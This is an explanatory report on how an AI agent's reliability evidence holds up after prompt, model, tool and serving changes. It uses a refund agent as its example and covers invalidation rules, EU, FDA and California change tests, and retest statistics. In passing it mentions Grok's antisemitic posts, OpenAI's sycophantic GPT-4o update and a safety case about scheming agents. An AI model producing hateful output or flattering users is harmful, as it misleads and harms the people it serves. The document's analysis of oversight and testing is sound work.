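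The largest shift in the index, a rise of 0.34 SD, came between May 21 and June 1, seven weeks after the latest deployment. Nothing in the change log explains it. Someone may have changed a setting stored outside the repository, the vendor may have updated a model without renaming it, or the mix of applicants may have changed. The April deployment could also have taken several batches to show its full effect.

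Zhang and Esposito use this unexplained movement to estimate how quickly an evaluation goes out of date. If the agent's quality changes randomly, the variance of the estimate after h weeks is P + qh, where P is the variance at the last evaluation and q is the variance added each week. They estimate q at 0.086², or about 0.0074. After about five weeks without an evaluation or a deployment, the uncertainty is as large as the April change of 0.20 SD. Other companies shouldn't adopt five weeks as a rule, because the 95% interval for q gives a range of 1 to 21 weeks and the estimate depends heavily on the single jump in late May.

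### Raters and judges have versions too

The raw ratings hid most of Zara's improvement. One reviewer scored every batch, and a second joined on May 21 and scored about half of the recordings from then on. On the same batches, the second reviewer's index scores averaged 0.79 SD lower than the first's. The batch an interview came from explained 1.4% of the variation in scores, while batch and reviewer together explained 16.2%.

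Zhang and Esposito model each score as

score = agent's quality in that batch + reviewer's severity + noise.

Because both reviewers scored the same batches, the researchers could estimate the difference in severity and adjust for it. Between May 9 and August 10, the adjusted index rose by 0.48 SD, but the change in reviewers lowered the raw average by 0.34 SD, so the raw average rose by only 0.13 SD after rounding. Over the whole period, the raw average was almost flat, rising by 0.002 SD a month, while the adjusted index rose by 0.102 SD a month. The first reviewer's scores alone showed a similar rise of 0.124 SD a month.

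A single correction for strictness would not have been enough, because the gap between the two reviewers depended on what they were judging. The second reviewer was much harsher than the first about latency, nearly agreed about conversation structure, and reported fewer critical failures. The gap also varied between batches, from 0.53 to 0.90 SD. If both reviewers had gradually become more lenient, the method would have counted that as an improvement in the agent. Support tickets provide some independent evidence that the improvement was real, since complaints about interviews fell by about 10% a month relative to technical complaints.

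Zhang and Esposito apply the same reasoning to language models that grade other models, writing that "a judge version is a rater". Suppose the shop's automated judge marks 1% of March refunds as wrong. The vendor then updates the judge's model, and the new judge marks 2% of April refunds as wrong. The shop should have the new judge regrade the March refunds. If it marks about 2% of those wrong too, the new judge probably caused the increase. If it marks about 1%, the agent or the mix of requests probably changed. To learn which judge is more accurate, the shop needs a sample that people have checked carefully.

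The shop can regrade only if it keeps the full transcripts and outcomes as well as the scores. With each score, it should also record the judge's model, prompt and grading rules, or the reviewer's name if a person graded it.

The grading form can also fail to capture a change. In a test version of Zara, reviewers' overall impression fell from 8.5 to 3.9 out of 10 while the nine detailed scores barely moved, so those scores didn't measure whatever had bothered the reviewers. The recording software can affect the ratings too. If an applicant lost the connection and rejoined, a bug could overwrite the first recording with the second, and a reviewer might then have blamed Zara for the missing part of the interview.

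## Deciding which evidence a change invalidates

When the shop learns that its agent has changed, it has to decide which evidence it can still use. An *invalidation trigger* is a change specified in advance as one that will invalidate a particular piece of evidence. For example, the shop could write beside its 1,000 logged refunds that they no longer count as evidence of the agent's error rate once the agent uses a new model snapshot.

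The agent's permission to pay refunds rests on three claims:

- *Limit:* no single payment above $200 goes out without approval. The payment software enforces this.
- *Destination:* refunds go only to the card that paid for the order. Code in the refund tool enforces this.
- *Error rate:* the agent proposes a wrong refund in about 1% of requests. This depends on everything that reaches the model, as well as the model itself.

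### Proposed rules for sorting changes

*R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) proposes an "Evidence Validity Register". Each entry records a claim, the test behind it, the test's configuration and conditions, its date and owner, a review date and sometimes an expiry date. Entries for high-consequence claims must also list invalidation triggers. The owner declares how strongly each piece of evidence depends on each component. When a component changes, someone labels the change by size and looks up the response.

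| Evidence's dependence on the component | Patch | Minor change | Major change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Review | Retest | Invalid |
| Relevant | No effect | Review | Retest |
| Peripheral | No effect | No effect | Review |

"Review" means a person confirms the evidence still holds. Evidence marked "retest" can support the existing permission until a set deadline, but can't support a wider permission. If evidence becomes invalid, the claim it supported counts as unresolved.

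Srivastava's example is an invented refund agent with four pieces of evidence. A patch to its prompt affects none of them. A major model change invalidates one, requires a retest of another and a review of a third, and leaves the fourth unaffected.

These results depend heavily on what the owner declares. One of the invented agent's claims is that a server rejects oversized refunds "regardless of model content". Yet the example lists the model as a critical dependency of the evidence for that claim, so a major model change invalidates that evidence. For its own limit claim, the shop would reasonably declare that the model is not a critical dependency. Srivastava calls the declarations illustrative and presents the register as an unvalidated proposal. A script reproduces the example's arithmetic, but this shows only that the rules give definite answers.

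*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), a working draft circulated for comment, proposes a signed "Profile" for each deployed agent. The Profile states that the agent is reliable at a given level of autonomy, for given uses and actions, under given controls. It has a validity interval and a machine-readable list of what invalidates it. Changes that would ordinarily void it include a new area of use, a more consequential type of action, the loss of a critical control, and a model or harness change "that can alter tested behavior".

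Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, starts from what the agent may do. A piece of evidence e counts at time t only if

Valid(e, t) and Applicable(e, Xₜ),

where Xₜ is the current state of the agent and its surroundings. Suppose someone tested a trading agent in a calm market. If the market then becomes volatile, the test result is still genuine, but it no longer applies. Policy turns the remaining evidence into the agent's *effective authority*, meaning the actions it may currently take, up to a ceiling that its principal has set. A change is "authority-material" only if the effective authority comes out different. Shajari tested a prototype in trading scenarios with a simulated broker and claims no results for other domains.

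Koch has the strictest rule about missing information. Each piece of evidence lists its dependencies, and an assessment of a change labels them unchanged, in need of revalidation, stale or unknown. An engineer may reuse the evidence only if the dependencies are unchanged and the list is complete. If the list has gaps, the engineer retests more. Koch's reference code and its tests show that a program can apply these rules, but there is no evidence yet from production.

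### Voiding everything or only dependent claims

Hsu and colleagues treat the Profile as a single claim, so a listed change voids all of it. Read literally, the rule would void the Profile after a spelling correction, because almost any prompt edit "can" alter a language model's behavior. Where many agents share a platform, a material change to the platform would void the Profile of every agent that relies on the platform's own Profile. At the bank BNY, for example, 20,000 employees are building agents on one platform. The draft limits this effect by asking platforms to track dependencies, so that an update invalidates only the Profiles that directly depend on it.

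Srivastava and Koch would invalidate only the evidence that depends on the changed part. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey about robots, similarly recommends linking each change or incident to the claims, assumptions and tests it affects, rather than recertifying the whole system every time.

The best argument for voiding all evidence after any change is that nobody knows all of an agent's dependencies. An outsider, such as a bank examiner, can also check a single status more easily than a long list. But a team that must repeat every test after every edit may put off useful updates or stop following the rule.

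The two approaches nearly always give the same result for the shop's error rate, because any change to the model or its input affects that claim. They differ on the payment limit and the destination. Fixed code enforces both, so the shop would learn almost nothing by repeating those tests after a prompt edit. The shop should therefore invalidate claim by claim, but only exempt a claim from retesting if code outside the model enforces it. Even if a Profile is void, the shop could still reuse some of its evidence, such as by citing the same payment limit test in a new Profile.

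### Whether size is a usable guide

Users of Srivastava's table have to judge how big a change is, but the length of a prompt edit is a poor guide to its effect, as Anthropic's edits to Claude Code showed. Version numbers are also a poor guide, since success on one set of agent tasks fell sharply between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1.

The most dangerous cell in the table is therefore the one that lets a patch to a "relevant" component pass unchecked. If xAI had used this table and classed Grok's prompt as relevant, the three lines it later blamed for antisemitic posts could have passed as a patch. Classing the prompt as critical would have required a review, but a reviewer can't tell by reading an edit whether it is harmless. For text that reaches the model, the shop should require a short replay of old requests instead of a review.

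The part of the system a change affects is a better guide than the size of the change. The robot survey recommends targeted regression tests for minor changes, and says that changes to a robot's body, physical authority, exposure to hazards or core behavior may need a new evaluation of the whole system. Shajari's approach doesn't consider size, which suits changes to permissions, since raising the limit from $200 to $2,000 adds one digit to a settings file but allows payments ten times as large. The approach is less helpful for a new snapshot, because only a retest can determine whether the old evidence still applies.

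Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues (2026), in *VITAL*, use potential harm to set the depth of testing and the triggers for repeating it. Their framework is for agents in drug development. It multiplies a score from 1 to 10 for the agent's autonomy by factors for reversibility, transparency and impact on patients:

R = A × reversibility × transparency × patient impact.

The refund agent carries out pre-approved actions, which scores 7. If its refunds are partly reversible (1.25) and its logs are transparent (1.0), then without the patient factor its risk is 8.75, or "moderate". Bank transfers are hard to reverse (1.5), so adding them raises the risk to 10.5, or "high", even if the model stays the same. The researchers describe the factors as illustrative and say that other fields would need their own measure of consequences. They applied the framework to four example uses, which doesn't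 show that its categories predict harm.

### Changes the vendor doesn't disclose

An invalidation trigger works only if somebody notices the change. If a vendor alters its serving stack without telling customers, the team running the agent won't know to consult the table or the list.

Under Koch's rule, an unknown dependency doesn't count as unchanged, so the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to reuse the evidence. Read strictly, the rule would stop a company that rents its model from ever relying on its own log, because the company never knows the version of the serving stack. Burugupalli and colleagues also assign the work to the user, who keeps a register of outside models, tools and data sources, with an owner and a contingency plan for each. Under the proposal by Hsu and colleagues, a named owner is responsible for the whole deployment, including the platform that hosts the model.

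It is reasonable to ask more of vendors, because a vendor knows when it makes a change and could tell every customer at once, while each customer would otherwise have to detect the change itself. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) argue that customers would benefit from "component safety cases", structured arguments about a model's safety that customers could build on. They report that frontier developers don't currently provide these. For a trial involving a fictional robot maker, they chose the risk of a scheming agent partly because Google DeepMind had already provided a safety case they might be able to use.

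The shop loses the money if an undisclosed change causes wrong refunds, so it can't wait for vendors to become more open. It can give its evidence an expiry date that applies even if nobody reports a change. Hsu and colleagues suggest in a footnote that a Profile could lapse after a fixed number of days unless someone renews it with fresh information. By default, Srivastava ends a permission after at most 90 days for the most closely monitored risks and 180 days for the next group.

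Those periods are illustrative, and there is little evidence for any particular number. Zhang and Esposito's estimate for their interview agent ranged from 1 to 21 weeks. A sensible organization would set a short period for a vendor that doesn't promise notice of changes, and a longer one for a vendor that announces them or offers signed evidence of what it runs.

### Eight changes to the refund agent

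The table applies these conclusions to the shop, assuming that the agent can pay only through the refund tool and that the payment rule's messages never reach the model.

| Change | Claims that survive | What to retest | What the agent may do meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typo fixed in the prompt | Limit, destination | Error rate, with a short replay of old requests | Work as usual on the old prompt |
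| New refund policy text: returns within 14 days, not 30 | Limit, destination | Error rate on requests whose correct answer changed, and on a sample of the rest | Pay for orders up to 14 days old; an employee decides the others |
| New snapshot | Limit, destination | Error rate on every type of refund | Stay on the old snapshot; if it's gone, propose refunds for approval |
| 4-bit serving | Limit, destination | Error rate, plus failed and corrected tool calls | Stay on the 16-bit version; if it's gone, propose refunds for approval |
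| Second host | Limit, destination; error rate on the first host | Error rate and tool calls on the second host | Pay without approval only through the first host |
| Bank-transfer tool added | None automatically | Limit on transfers, error rate on all refunds, resistance to fraud | Work without the tool |
| Approval filter removed | Destination, error rate | The limit, after the shop installs a new filter | Draft refunds but pay nothing |
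| Policy documents re-indexed | Limit, destination | Searches first, then error rate wherever the results changed | Use the old index |

The policy change shows why Shajari separates validity from applicability. If the old policy allowed a refund after 20 days, a log entry recording that refund is still accurate, but it no longer shows what the agent should do. The shop can retest the agent on the same requests after correcting the expected answers. It can also enforce the temporary 14-day cutoff in code, using the purchase date in the order system.

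After re-indexing, the shop can start by rerunning just the searches from all 1,000 logged requests on the old and new indexes. Where both return the same passages in the same order, the model receives the same policy text, and the old result still counts if nothing else changed. If the results differ for only 60 requests, the shop can retest those first. New kinds of request could still reveal a problem that the log doesn't contain.

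Adding the bank-transfer tool makes the destination claim false, because money can now go to an account that didn't pay for the order. The limit still holds only if the payment rule also covers transfers, which the shop has to check. The shop also needs to retest the error rate, even for ordinary card refunds, because the model now reads another tool description. After the agent passes the retest, an employee should still approve each transfer until the agent has a reliability record for transfers.

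The approval filter holds payments above $200 until an employee approves them. Removing it makes the limit claim false, and retesting can't restore the claim while the filter is missing. The error-rate evidence is still valid because the model receives the same input as before, but an ordinary mistake can now cost far more. For example, the agent could send $4,500 for a $45 kettle. The shop should take away the agent's ability to pay until a new limit works.

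The proposed schemes would handle some of these cases differently. Hsu and colleagues would void the whole Profile for the bank-transfer tool, and for a new snapshot if it could alter tested behavior. Under Srivastava's table, the typo could go unchecked. Koch's rule would bar reusing the first host's record on a second host whose settings are unknown, which agrees with the table above.

### Restrictions during a retest

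The safest option is usually to keep the old configuration running while testing the new one. The shop can do this for most changes it makes itself, so the agent loses no autonomy. If the old version is no longer available, for example because a vendor retired a snapshot or changed one without notice, the shop needs to temporarily restrict the agent.

Srivastava doesn't consider it sufficient to limit the changed agent to a small share of the work while a high-consequence claim is unresolved. Sending the agent 5% of requests reduces the number of people harmed but doesn't prevent the harm. The shop would also need a control outside the model to block the harm. Srivastava counts any irreversible consequence as high, so this rule would cover transfers that the shop can't recover.

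Shajari allows more gradual steps. A trading agent might keep working with smaller positions, need approval for each trade or only make recommendations. After a change it expects to be harmless, the shop could reasonably set a temporary $50 limit, because each mistake would cost little and the shop could recover some of the money. It should also limit the daily total. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* adds that a reduced mode needs its own stated boundary.

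Employee approval only helps if the employee checks the refunds. If a new model gets 3% of refunds wrong and employees catch 80% of the errors, 0.6% of refunds go out wrong. If they click "approve" without looking, all 3% do. Hsu and colleagues would classify an agent by what its approval logs show, such as how long people take and how often they edit or reject a proposal. They and Srivastava also suggest planting known errors to see how many of them reviewers catch. The shop could plant a few wrong refunds that the payment system will not pay.

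Refunds already waiting in a queue also need a new check when the agent's limit drops. Shajari numbers each version of an agent's authority. In one example, an order receives permission under version 41. While it waits in a queue, new evidence reduces the agent's trading limit, which creates version 42. The software that places the order must reject the old permission and request a new one if anyone still wants the trade. Similarly, if the shop lowers its limit to $50 at noon, a $150 refund that the agent approved at 11:55 shouldn't go out at 12:05 without a new check.

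### Many small changes

A series of edits can invalidate a reliability record even if each edit passes its own check. Srivastava's rules don't model how patches accumulate and leave each organization to set a limit.

Suppose the shop makes ten prompt edits in three months, and each raises the error rate by 0.1 percentage points, so the rate doubles from 1% to 2%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a single edit's effect, the shop would need about 163,000 independent test requests per version. To have the same chance of detecting the combined effect, it could compare the latest version with the original using only about 2,300 per version.

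The risk of sudden failures also accumulates. If each edit has a 5% chance of breaking something that a short replay misses, the chance of at least one such failure after ten edits is 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Edits can also interact, as they did in OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update.

The shop can control this with three rules. First, it should judge each edit by the total difference from the configuration that produced the record, not from the previous version, so that ten one-sentence edits count as a rewritten prompt. Second, it should run a full retest after a fixed number of edits, such as ten, or when the evidence expires, whichever comes first. Third, it should keep every revision, so that if the full retest fails, it can return to the original and add the edits back in groups to find the cause.

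In Zhang and Zhang's framework, as Shajari describes it, a permission has a "transition envelope". The system can suspend the permission if the agent or its context has changed too much, even when the requested action is within the agent's limit. Measuring that change from the original configuration would catch a long series of small edits that add up.

Permissions can grow gradually in the same way. Eight increases of 10% would raise the $200 limit to about $429, though each increase looks small. A fixed ceiling prevents this, and so does Srivastava's rule that evidence awaiting a retest can't support wider authority. The shop should also check every proposed limit against the sizes of the refunds in its log.

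## When the law treats a changed system as new

The previous section's rules for invalidating evidence are voluntary, but some changes to an AI system legally require the company to repeat an assessment, go back to a regulator or publish a report. The European Union, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and California use different tests to decide which changes do so.

### The EU's "substantial modification"

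The EU's AI Act places its strictest duties on *high-risk* systems. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses such as recruitment, and Annex I covers regulated products such as medical devices. The *provider* of a high-risk system, usually the company that developed it, must carry out a *conformity assessment* before release to show that the system meets the Act's requirements, which include accuracy and robustness. The shop's refund agent probably isn't high-risk, but if the shop built an agent to rank job applicants, it would be the provider of a high-risk system.

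Under the definition on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, a change after release is a *substantial modification* if it meets two conditions:

1. The provider did not foresee or plan the change in the initial conformity assessment.
2. The change affects the system's compliance with the requirements, or alters the intended purpose for which the provider assessed it.

Under Recital 128 of the Act, a system counts as new and should go through a new conformity assessment after a change that may affect its compliance, such as a new operating system or software architecture. A system that keeps learning after release doesn't become new each time it adapts, if its provider determined those changes in advance and assessed them. An agent that retrains every night could therefore legally remain the same system for years.

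Under the article, a change must affect compliance, while the recital covers changes that "may affect" it. The difference matters for new weights, because nobody knows whether they made the agent less accurate until someone tests them.

CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, describes a retailer that buys a hiring system assessed for entry-level jobs. The retailer starts using it to choose employees for promotion, gives it attendance and performance data, and adds a feature that judges applicants' videos. If the initial assessment didn't anticipate these changes, CERRE considers them likely to be a substantial modification. It finds four smaller changes harder to classify:

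- The retailer uses the system for all its job openings.
- Staff retrain it on the latest twelve months of applications, which may slightly shift its performance between demographic groups.
- Staff adjust the scoring weights and lower the cut-off for the shortlist, using the vendor's own settings page.
- The vendor replaces the underlying model with a newer version, which significantly changes the system's accuracy.

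Even the model swap might not make the system legally new if the initial assessment anticipated it. CERRE points out that providers therefore have a strategic choice about how broadly to write the assessment. The shop might hope to cover every future snapshot by mentioning "regular model updates", but it's unclear whether a regulator would accept such a vague plan. In June 2026, the Commission was still preparing guidelines on the question.

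The AI Act's high-risk rules don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for Annex III systems and August 2, 2028 for Annex I systems. It left the definition of substantial modification unchanged. Systems already on the market by those dates stay exempt until someone makes "significant changes in their designs", which Recital 177 of the Act treats as essentially equivalent to a substantial modification. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 even if their designs don't change.

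Suppose the shop puts its hiring agent into service in November 2027. It stays exempt if it installs new weights later that month, but it might have to meet all the high-risk requirements if it waits until January 2028 to install them. The exemption therefore gives companies a reason to keep an old model running, even if a newer one would make fewer mistakes.

The Omnibus also expands suppliers' duties. When another company modifies a system and thereby becomes the new provider of a high-risk system, the original provider must share technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. The original provider can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one. The provider of a high-risk system must also agree in writing with its model and tool suppliers on the information and access it needs. The shop could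 use that agreement to demand notice of new weights, though the regulation doesn't mention it.

### The compute threshold for modified models

The AI Act has separate duties for providers of *general-purpose AI models*, such as the language models behind most agents. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that fine-tunes someone else's model becomes a provider only if the fine-tuning uses more than one-third of the original model's *training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations used to train it. The company then has to document only its changes and the new training data.

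*Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, by the law firm Slaughter and May, describes compute as an indicative criterion for whether a modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's guidelines are not legally binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

Suppose the shop fine-tunes an open model with 8 billion parameters, which its developer trained on 15 trillion tokens. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, by a common rule of thumb.

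- The original training took 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³ operations.
- One-third of that is 2.4 × 10²³.
- The shop trains three times on 1,000 refund conversations of 2,000 tokens each, or 6 million tokens in total. This takes 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (6 × 10⁶) ≈ 2.9 × 10¹⁷ operations.

The threshold is about 830,000 times the compute the shop used, so the shop would have to train on 5 trillion tokens to cross it. If the shop couldn't find or estimate the compute used to train the original model, it would use a fixed threshold instead. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* gives the fixed threshold as one-third of 10²³ operations, or one-third of 10²⁵ for a model with *systemic risk*, a category for the most capable models. The lower figure is still more than 100,000 times what the shop used. Yet a fine-tune as small as the shop's could teach the agent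 to approve every request.

The threshold doesn't apply to the original developer. The law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains that anything that developer later builds from the same large pre-training run is part of the same model's lifecycle and never counts as a new model.

### The FDA's predetermined change control plans

The FDA reviews many medical devices before companies can sell them, and some later changes require a new submission. A *predetermined change control plan* lets a manufacturer obtain permission for future changes in advance. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), its final guidance for devices that use AI, recommends three parts:

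- a description of the planned modifications;
- the methods for developing, validating and implementing them;
- an assessment of their impact.

The FDA reviews a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) along with the device. If it authorizes both, the manufacturer can make the changes described in the plan without another submission, as long as it follows the plan. StarFish Medical's *Understanding the FDA's New PCCP Guidance for AI-Enabled Medical Device Software* adds that plans are only for changes that would otherwise need a new submission, and that such changes still need FDA review if the plan doesn't cover them.

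The law firm King & Spalding's *Predetermined Change Control Plans (PCCPs) for Medical Devices* reports that the FDA's 2024 draft guidance for all kinds of devices called for plans to include only a few specific modifications that the manufacturer can verify and validate. In slides about that draft, the FDA also listed acceptance criteria set in advance.

Suppose a company sells software that flags possible strokes on brain scans. Its plan might allow yearly retraining on images from new scanners, as long as the software still finds at least 95% of the strokes in a fixed test set. The company could release a retrained version without a new submission if it found 96% of the strokes, but the plan would not cover a version that found 94%, or an added feature that recommends treatment.

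This is the most useful of the legal tests as a model for a reliability record, because the manufacturer chooses how to evaluate a change and what score passes before it sees the results. It would be hard to use with a rented language model, since a manufacturer can't describe changes that its vendor hasn't announced.

### California's undefined term

California's SB 53 applies to developers of frontier models, defined as broadly capable models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Section 22757.12 of the Business and Professions Code requires these developers to publish a transparency report by the time they deploy a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The report includes facts such as the release date, intended uses and restrictions. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk. These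 duties are in effect, according to the National Law Review.

The law doesn't define "substantially modified", though the full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a dozen other terms. Large developers must publish how they decide when a model has changed enough to need a new report, so two companies could treat similar updates differently. Smaller frontier developers must also publish reports, but don't have to explain how they decide. California's Department of Technology must review only the law's definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" each year.

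Later training can also bring a model under the law, because operations used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count toward the 10²⁶ threshold. If a developer trained a model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations and then added 2 × 10²⁵ of reinforcement learning, the total of 1.1 × 10²⁶ would make it a frontier model.

From a new report, the shop would learn that there is a new version but little about how it handles refunds. The report doesn't have to compare the new version with the previous one or give any error rate on ordinary tasks.

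### A prompt edit, a fine-tune and a new tool

The table applies each test to three changes a company might make to an agent built on someone else's model. The first row is for a hiring agent after the high-risk rules take effect, and the third is for a medical device.

| Test | What decides | Prompt edit | Fine-tune | New tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU substantial modification | The initial assessment, compliance and intended purpose | Yes, if unplanned and it affects compliance or purpose | Same test; planned and assessed retraining is exempt | Same test; likely for unplanned video analysis |
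| EU compute threshold | Training compute | No; it uses none | Only above one-third of the original compute | No; it uses none |
| FDA plan | Changes authorized in advance | No new submission if the plan covers it | Same | Same |
| SB 53 | The model developer's own criteria | No duty for the company | No duty, unless the company is itself a frontier developer | No duty for the company |

It is unclear whether SB 53 treats a frontier developer's edit to its own model's system prompt as a substantial modification. The law defines an AI model as an "engineered or machine-based system", which covers more than the weights, so a developer could count a major prompt edit. It could also decide that only new training counts.

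### When legal status and behavior diverge

A change can be minor in law and still make an agent much less reliable. GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 have the same initial training, according to Wang and colleagues, so they would be one model under the Commission's guidelines as Orrick describes them. But GPT-5.1 did much worse on the agent tests discussed earlier. The three prompt lines that xAI blamed for Grok's antisemitic posts required no training compute.

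CERRE describes a less obvious case in a hospital. One AI system estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and another uses that estimate to set the sensitivity of its alarms afterwards. The first system's vendor recalibrates it on newer patient data, as its plan allows, and it becomes more accurate for elderly patients. The update probably isn't a substantial modification. But the alarm system now receives scores that mean something different from those in its tests, so it may perform worse even though nobody has changed it. The shop would face the same problem if its refund agent relied on another company's fraud score.

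The law can also treat a system as new when its behavior hasn't changed. A new operating system is one of the recital's examples, but an agent could give exactly the same answers on it. A company can also become the provider of a high-risk system without any change to the underlying model. In another of CERRE's examples, a company licenses a general chat system and uses it to build a tool that filters job applicants, and this new purpose brings the high-risk duties. Treating the system as new makes sense for a reliability record too, because good results in answering office questions are weak evidence of how well it will filter applicants.

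Agents make purpose harder to determine. If a vendor adds tools and planning to a company's general assistant, the assistant might start contributing to hiring decisions, although nobody deployed it for that. CERRE considers the EU rule poorly suited to this case because it depends on someone deliberately choosing a purpose.

These tests were written to address product requirements, medical safety and catastrophic risk, not to decide how much autonomy an agent has earned. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The shop could raise its refund agent's limit from $200 to $2,000 without triggering any of the tests.

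The EU test comes closest for high-risk systems, because human oversight is one of the Act's requirements. If the shop stopped having an employee check the hiring agent's rankings, that could count as a substantial modification. The new assessment would cover whether the remaining oversight meets the Act's requirements, but the shop would still have to decide whether the agent's record justifies less supervision. To make that decision, it could borrow the FDA's format and write down each planned change, the test it will run and the passing score in advance.

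## Retesting after a change and restoring autonomy

To restore the $200 permission after a change, the shop must decide how many refunds to test and how many errors to allow. Both numbers depend on how much the old record showed.

The log's ten errors in 1,000 refunds give an exact 95% *confidence interval* of 0.48% to 1.83% for the error rate. If the true rate were 0.48%, the chance of seeing ten or more errors in 1,000 refunds would be 2.5%, and if it were 1.83%, the chance of seeing ten or fewer would also be 2.5%. This calculation assumes that errors are independent and that future requests resemble the logged ones.

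### The zero-failure test

The simplest retest allows no errors. If an agent gets a share r of refunds wrong, the chance that n refunds in a row are all correct is (1 − r)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that r is below 1%, the shop needs

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1,

which gives the 299 correct refunds in a row mentioned earlier. As a shortcut, the upper limit after n clean runs is about 3/n.

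By the same arithmetic, an unchanged agent with a 1% error rate would pass this test only about 5% of the time, so the shop would nearly always reject an agent as good as the one it had. An agent would need an error rate of about 1 in 6,000 to pass 95% of the time.

Running a longer test and allowing a few errors doesn't help an agent whose error rate is exactly 1%, because any test that requires 95% confidence that the rate is below 1% will pass that agent at most 5% of the time. The old record wouldn't meet this standard either, since its confidence interval extends to 1.83%. The zero-failure test is better suited to errors that should almost never happen, such as paying the wrong person.

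### Testing against a margin

A *non-inferiority test* checks whether a new version is worse than the old one by more than a stated margin. As *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) describes it, the tester starts by assuming that the new version is unacceptably worse, and accepts it only if the data are inconsistent with that assumption. The tester sets the margin using knowledge of the task, before seeing any results.

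Suppose the shop takes 1% as the old rate and allows a margin of one percentage point, so the new version must show a rate below 2%. At 100 refunds a week, an extra point would mean about 52 more wrong refunds a year, or $2,340 if each were for a $45 kettle. The number of runs needed is about

n = [1.645 × √(0.02 × 0.98) + 0.84 × √(0.01 × 0.99)]² / 0.01² ≈ 990.

The 1.645 limits the chance of passing an agent with a 2% error rate to 5%. The 0.84 gives the test a *power* of 80%, which is the chance that an agent with a 1% error rate passes. The table gives exact or nearly exact versions of this test for three limits.

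| Error rate to rule out | Runs | Most errors allowed | Chance that a 1% agent passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 303 | 4 | 81% |
| 2% | 1,000 | 12 | 79% |
| 1.5% | 3,200 | 36 | 79% |

These tests treat the old rate as known. If that rate was really 0.5%, a new version at 1.9% would be nearly four times worse and could sometimes still pass. The shop can avoid relying on the old estimate by running both versions on separate requests, which takes about 1,200 runs of each for the same margin and power.

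An observed drop in success rate smaller than the allowed margin isn't enough to pass a retest, because the true drop could be larger. *REFLEX with Jev for Efficient Selective Control in LLM Agents* (2026) set a rule in advance that the observed success rate could fall by no more than two points. All three model families met this rule, but the 95% interval for Kimi included a drop of five points, so the paper concludes that Kimi's non-inferiority was not established.

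*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) proposes adding a third verdict, "inconclusive", to pass and fail. If an agent must succeed at least 85% of the time and succeeds in 90% of its test runs, the result is inconclusive after 50 or 100 runs and a pass after 200. Bhardwaj also offers a Bayesian version of the test. The shop could use the agent's earlier record as the starting estimate, but this is hard to justify after a change as large as new weights.

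### Running both versions on the same requests

A *paired test* gives both versions the same requests, so neither version gets a harder set. Suppose the shop replays 1,000 requests. The old version gets 10 wrong and the new one gets 20 wrong, including 6 that both get wrong. If the shop treated the two sets of results as separate samples, the difference would fall just short of statistical significance.

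McNemar's test, which Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, recommend for comparing agents, uses only the requests on which the versions differ. Only the old version failed on 4, and only the new version failed on 14:

χ² = (|4 − 14| − 1)² / (4 + 14) = 4.5.

This exceeds 3.84, the threshold for significance at the 5% level, so the shop has good evidence that the new version is worse.

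Pairing can also reduce the number of requests needed for a non-inferiority test. If both versions have a 1% error rate and half of each version's errors are on requests that the other also gets wrong, about 620 paired requests are enough for a one-point margin, compared with 1,200 separate requests per version. If errors fall on random requests, pairing makes almost no difference to the number needed. Rabanser and colleagues measured low outcome consistency, which suggests that the shop shouldn't count on the full reduction.

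### Repeated runs

An agent's results can vary a great deal between identical runs. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) tested twelve combinations of model, scaffold and temperature ten times each on 500 software repairs. Within each combination, the best and worst runs were 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points apart. One agent solved 34.4% of the tasks on an average attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and 15.5% all five times.

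With the typical spread in that study, detecting a two-point difference takes nine full runs of each version, and a one-point difference takes 36. The shop can't copy those numbers, because the results of an agent that is right 99% of the time can vary less between runs. On 500 refunds, the standard deviation of its error rate between runs would be at most 0.44 points, though that is still almost half of its 1% error rate.

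Repeating a request is less informative than testing a new one. Mustahsan and colleagues write the variance of a measured success rate as

σ_b²/n + σ_w²/(nT),

where n is the number of tasks, T the number of runs per task, σ_b² the variance between tasks and σ_w² the variance between runs of the same task. If the budget nT is fixed, the second term is fixed too, so the tester should use as many different tasks as possible.

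The *intraclass correlation*, σ_b²/(σ_b² + σ_w²), is the share of variance that comes from differences between tasks. Mustahsan and colleagues measured values from 0.30 to 0.77 on the general-assistant tasks in GAIA. At a value of 0.6, running 200 requests five times each (1,000 runs) gives about as much information about the error rate as running 294 requests once each.

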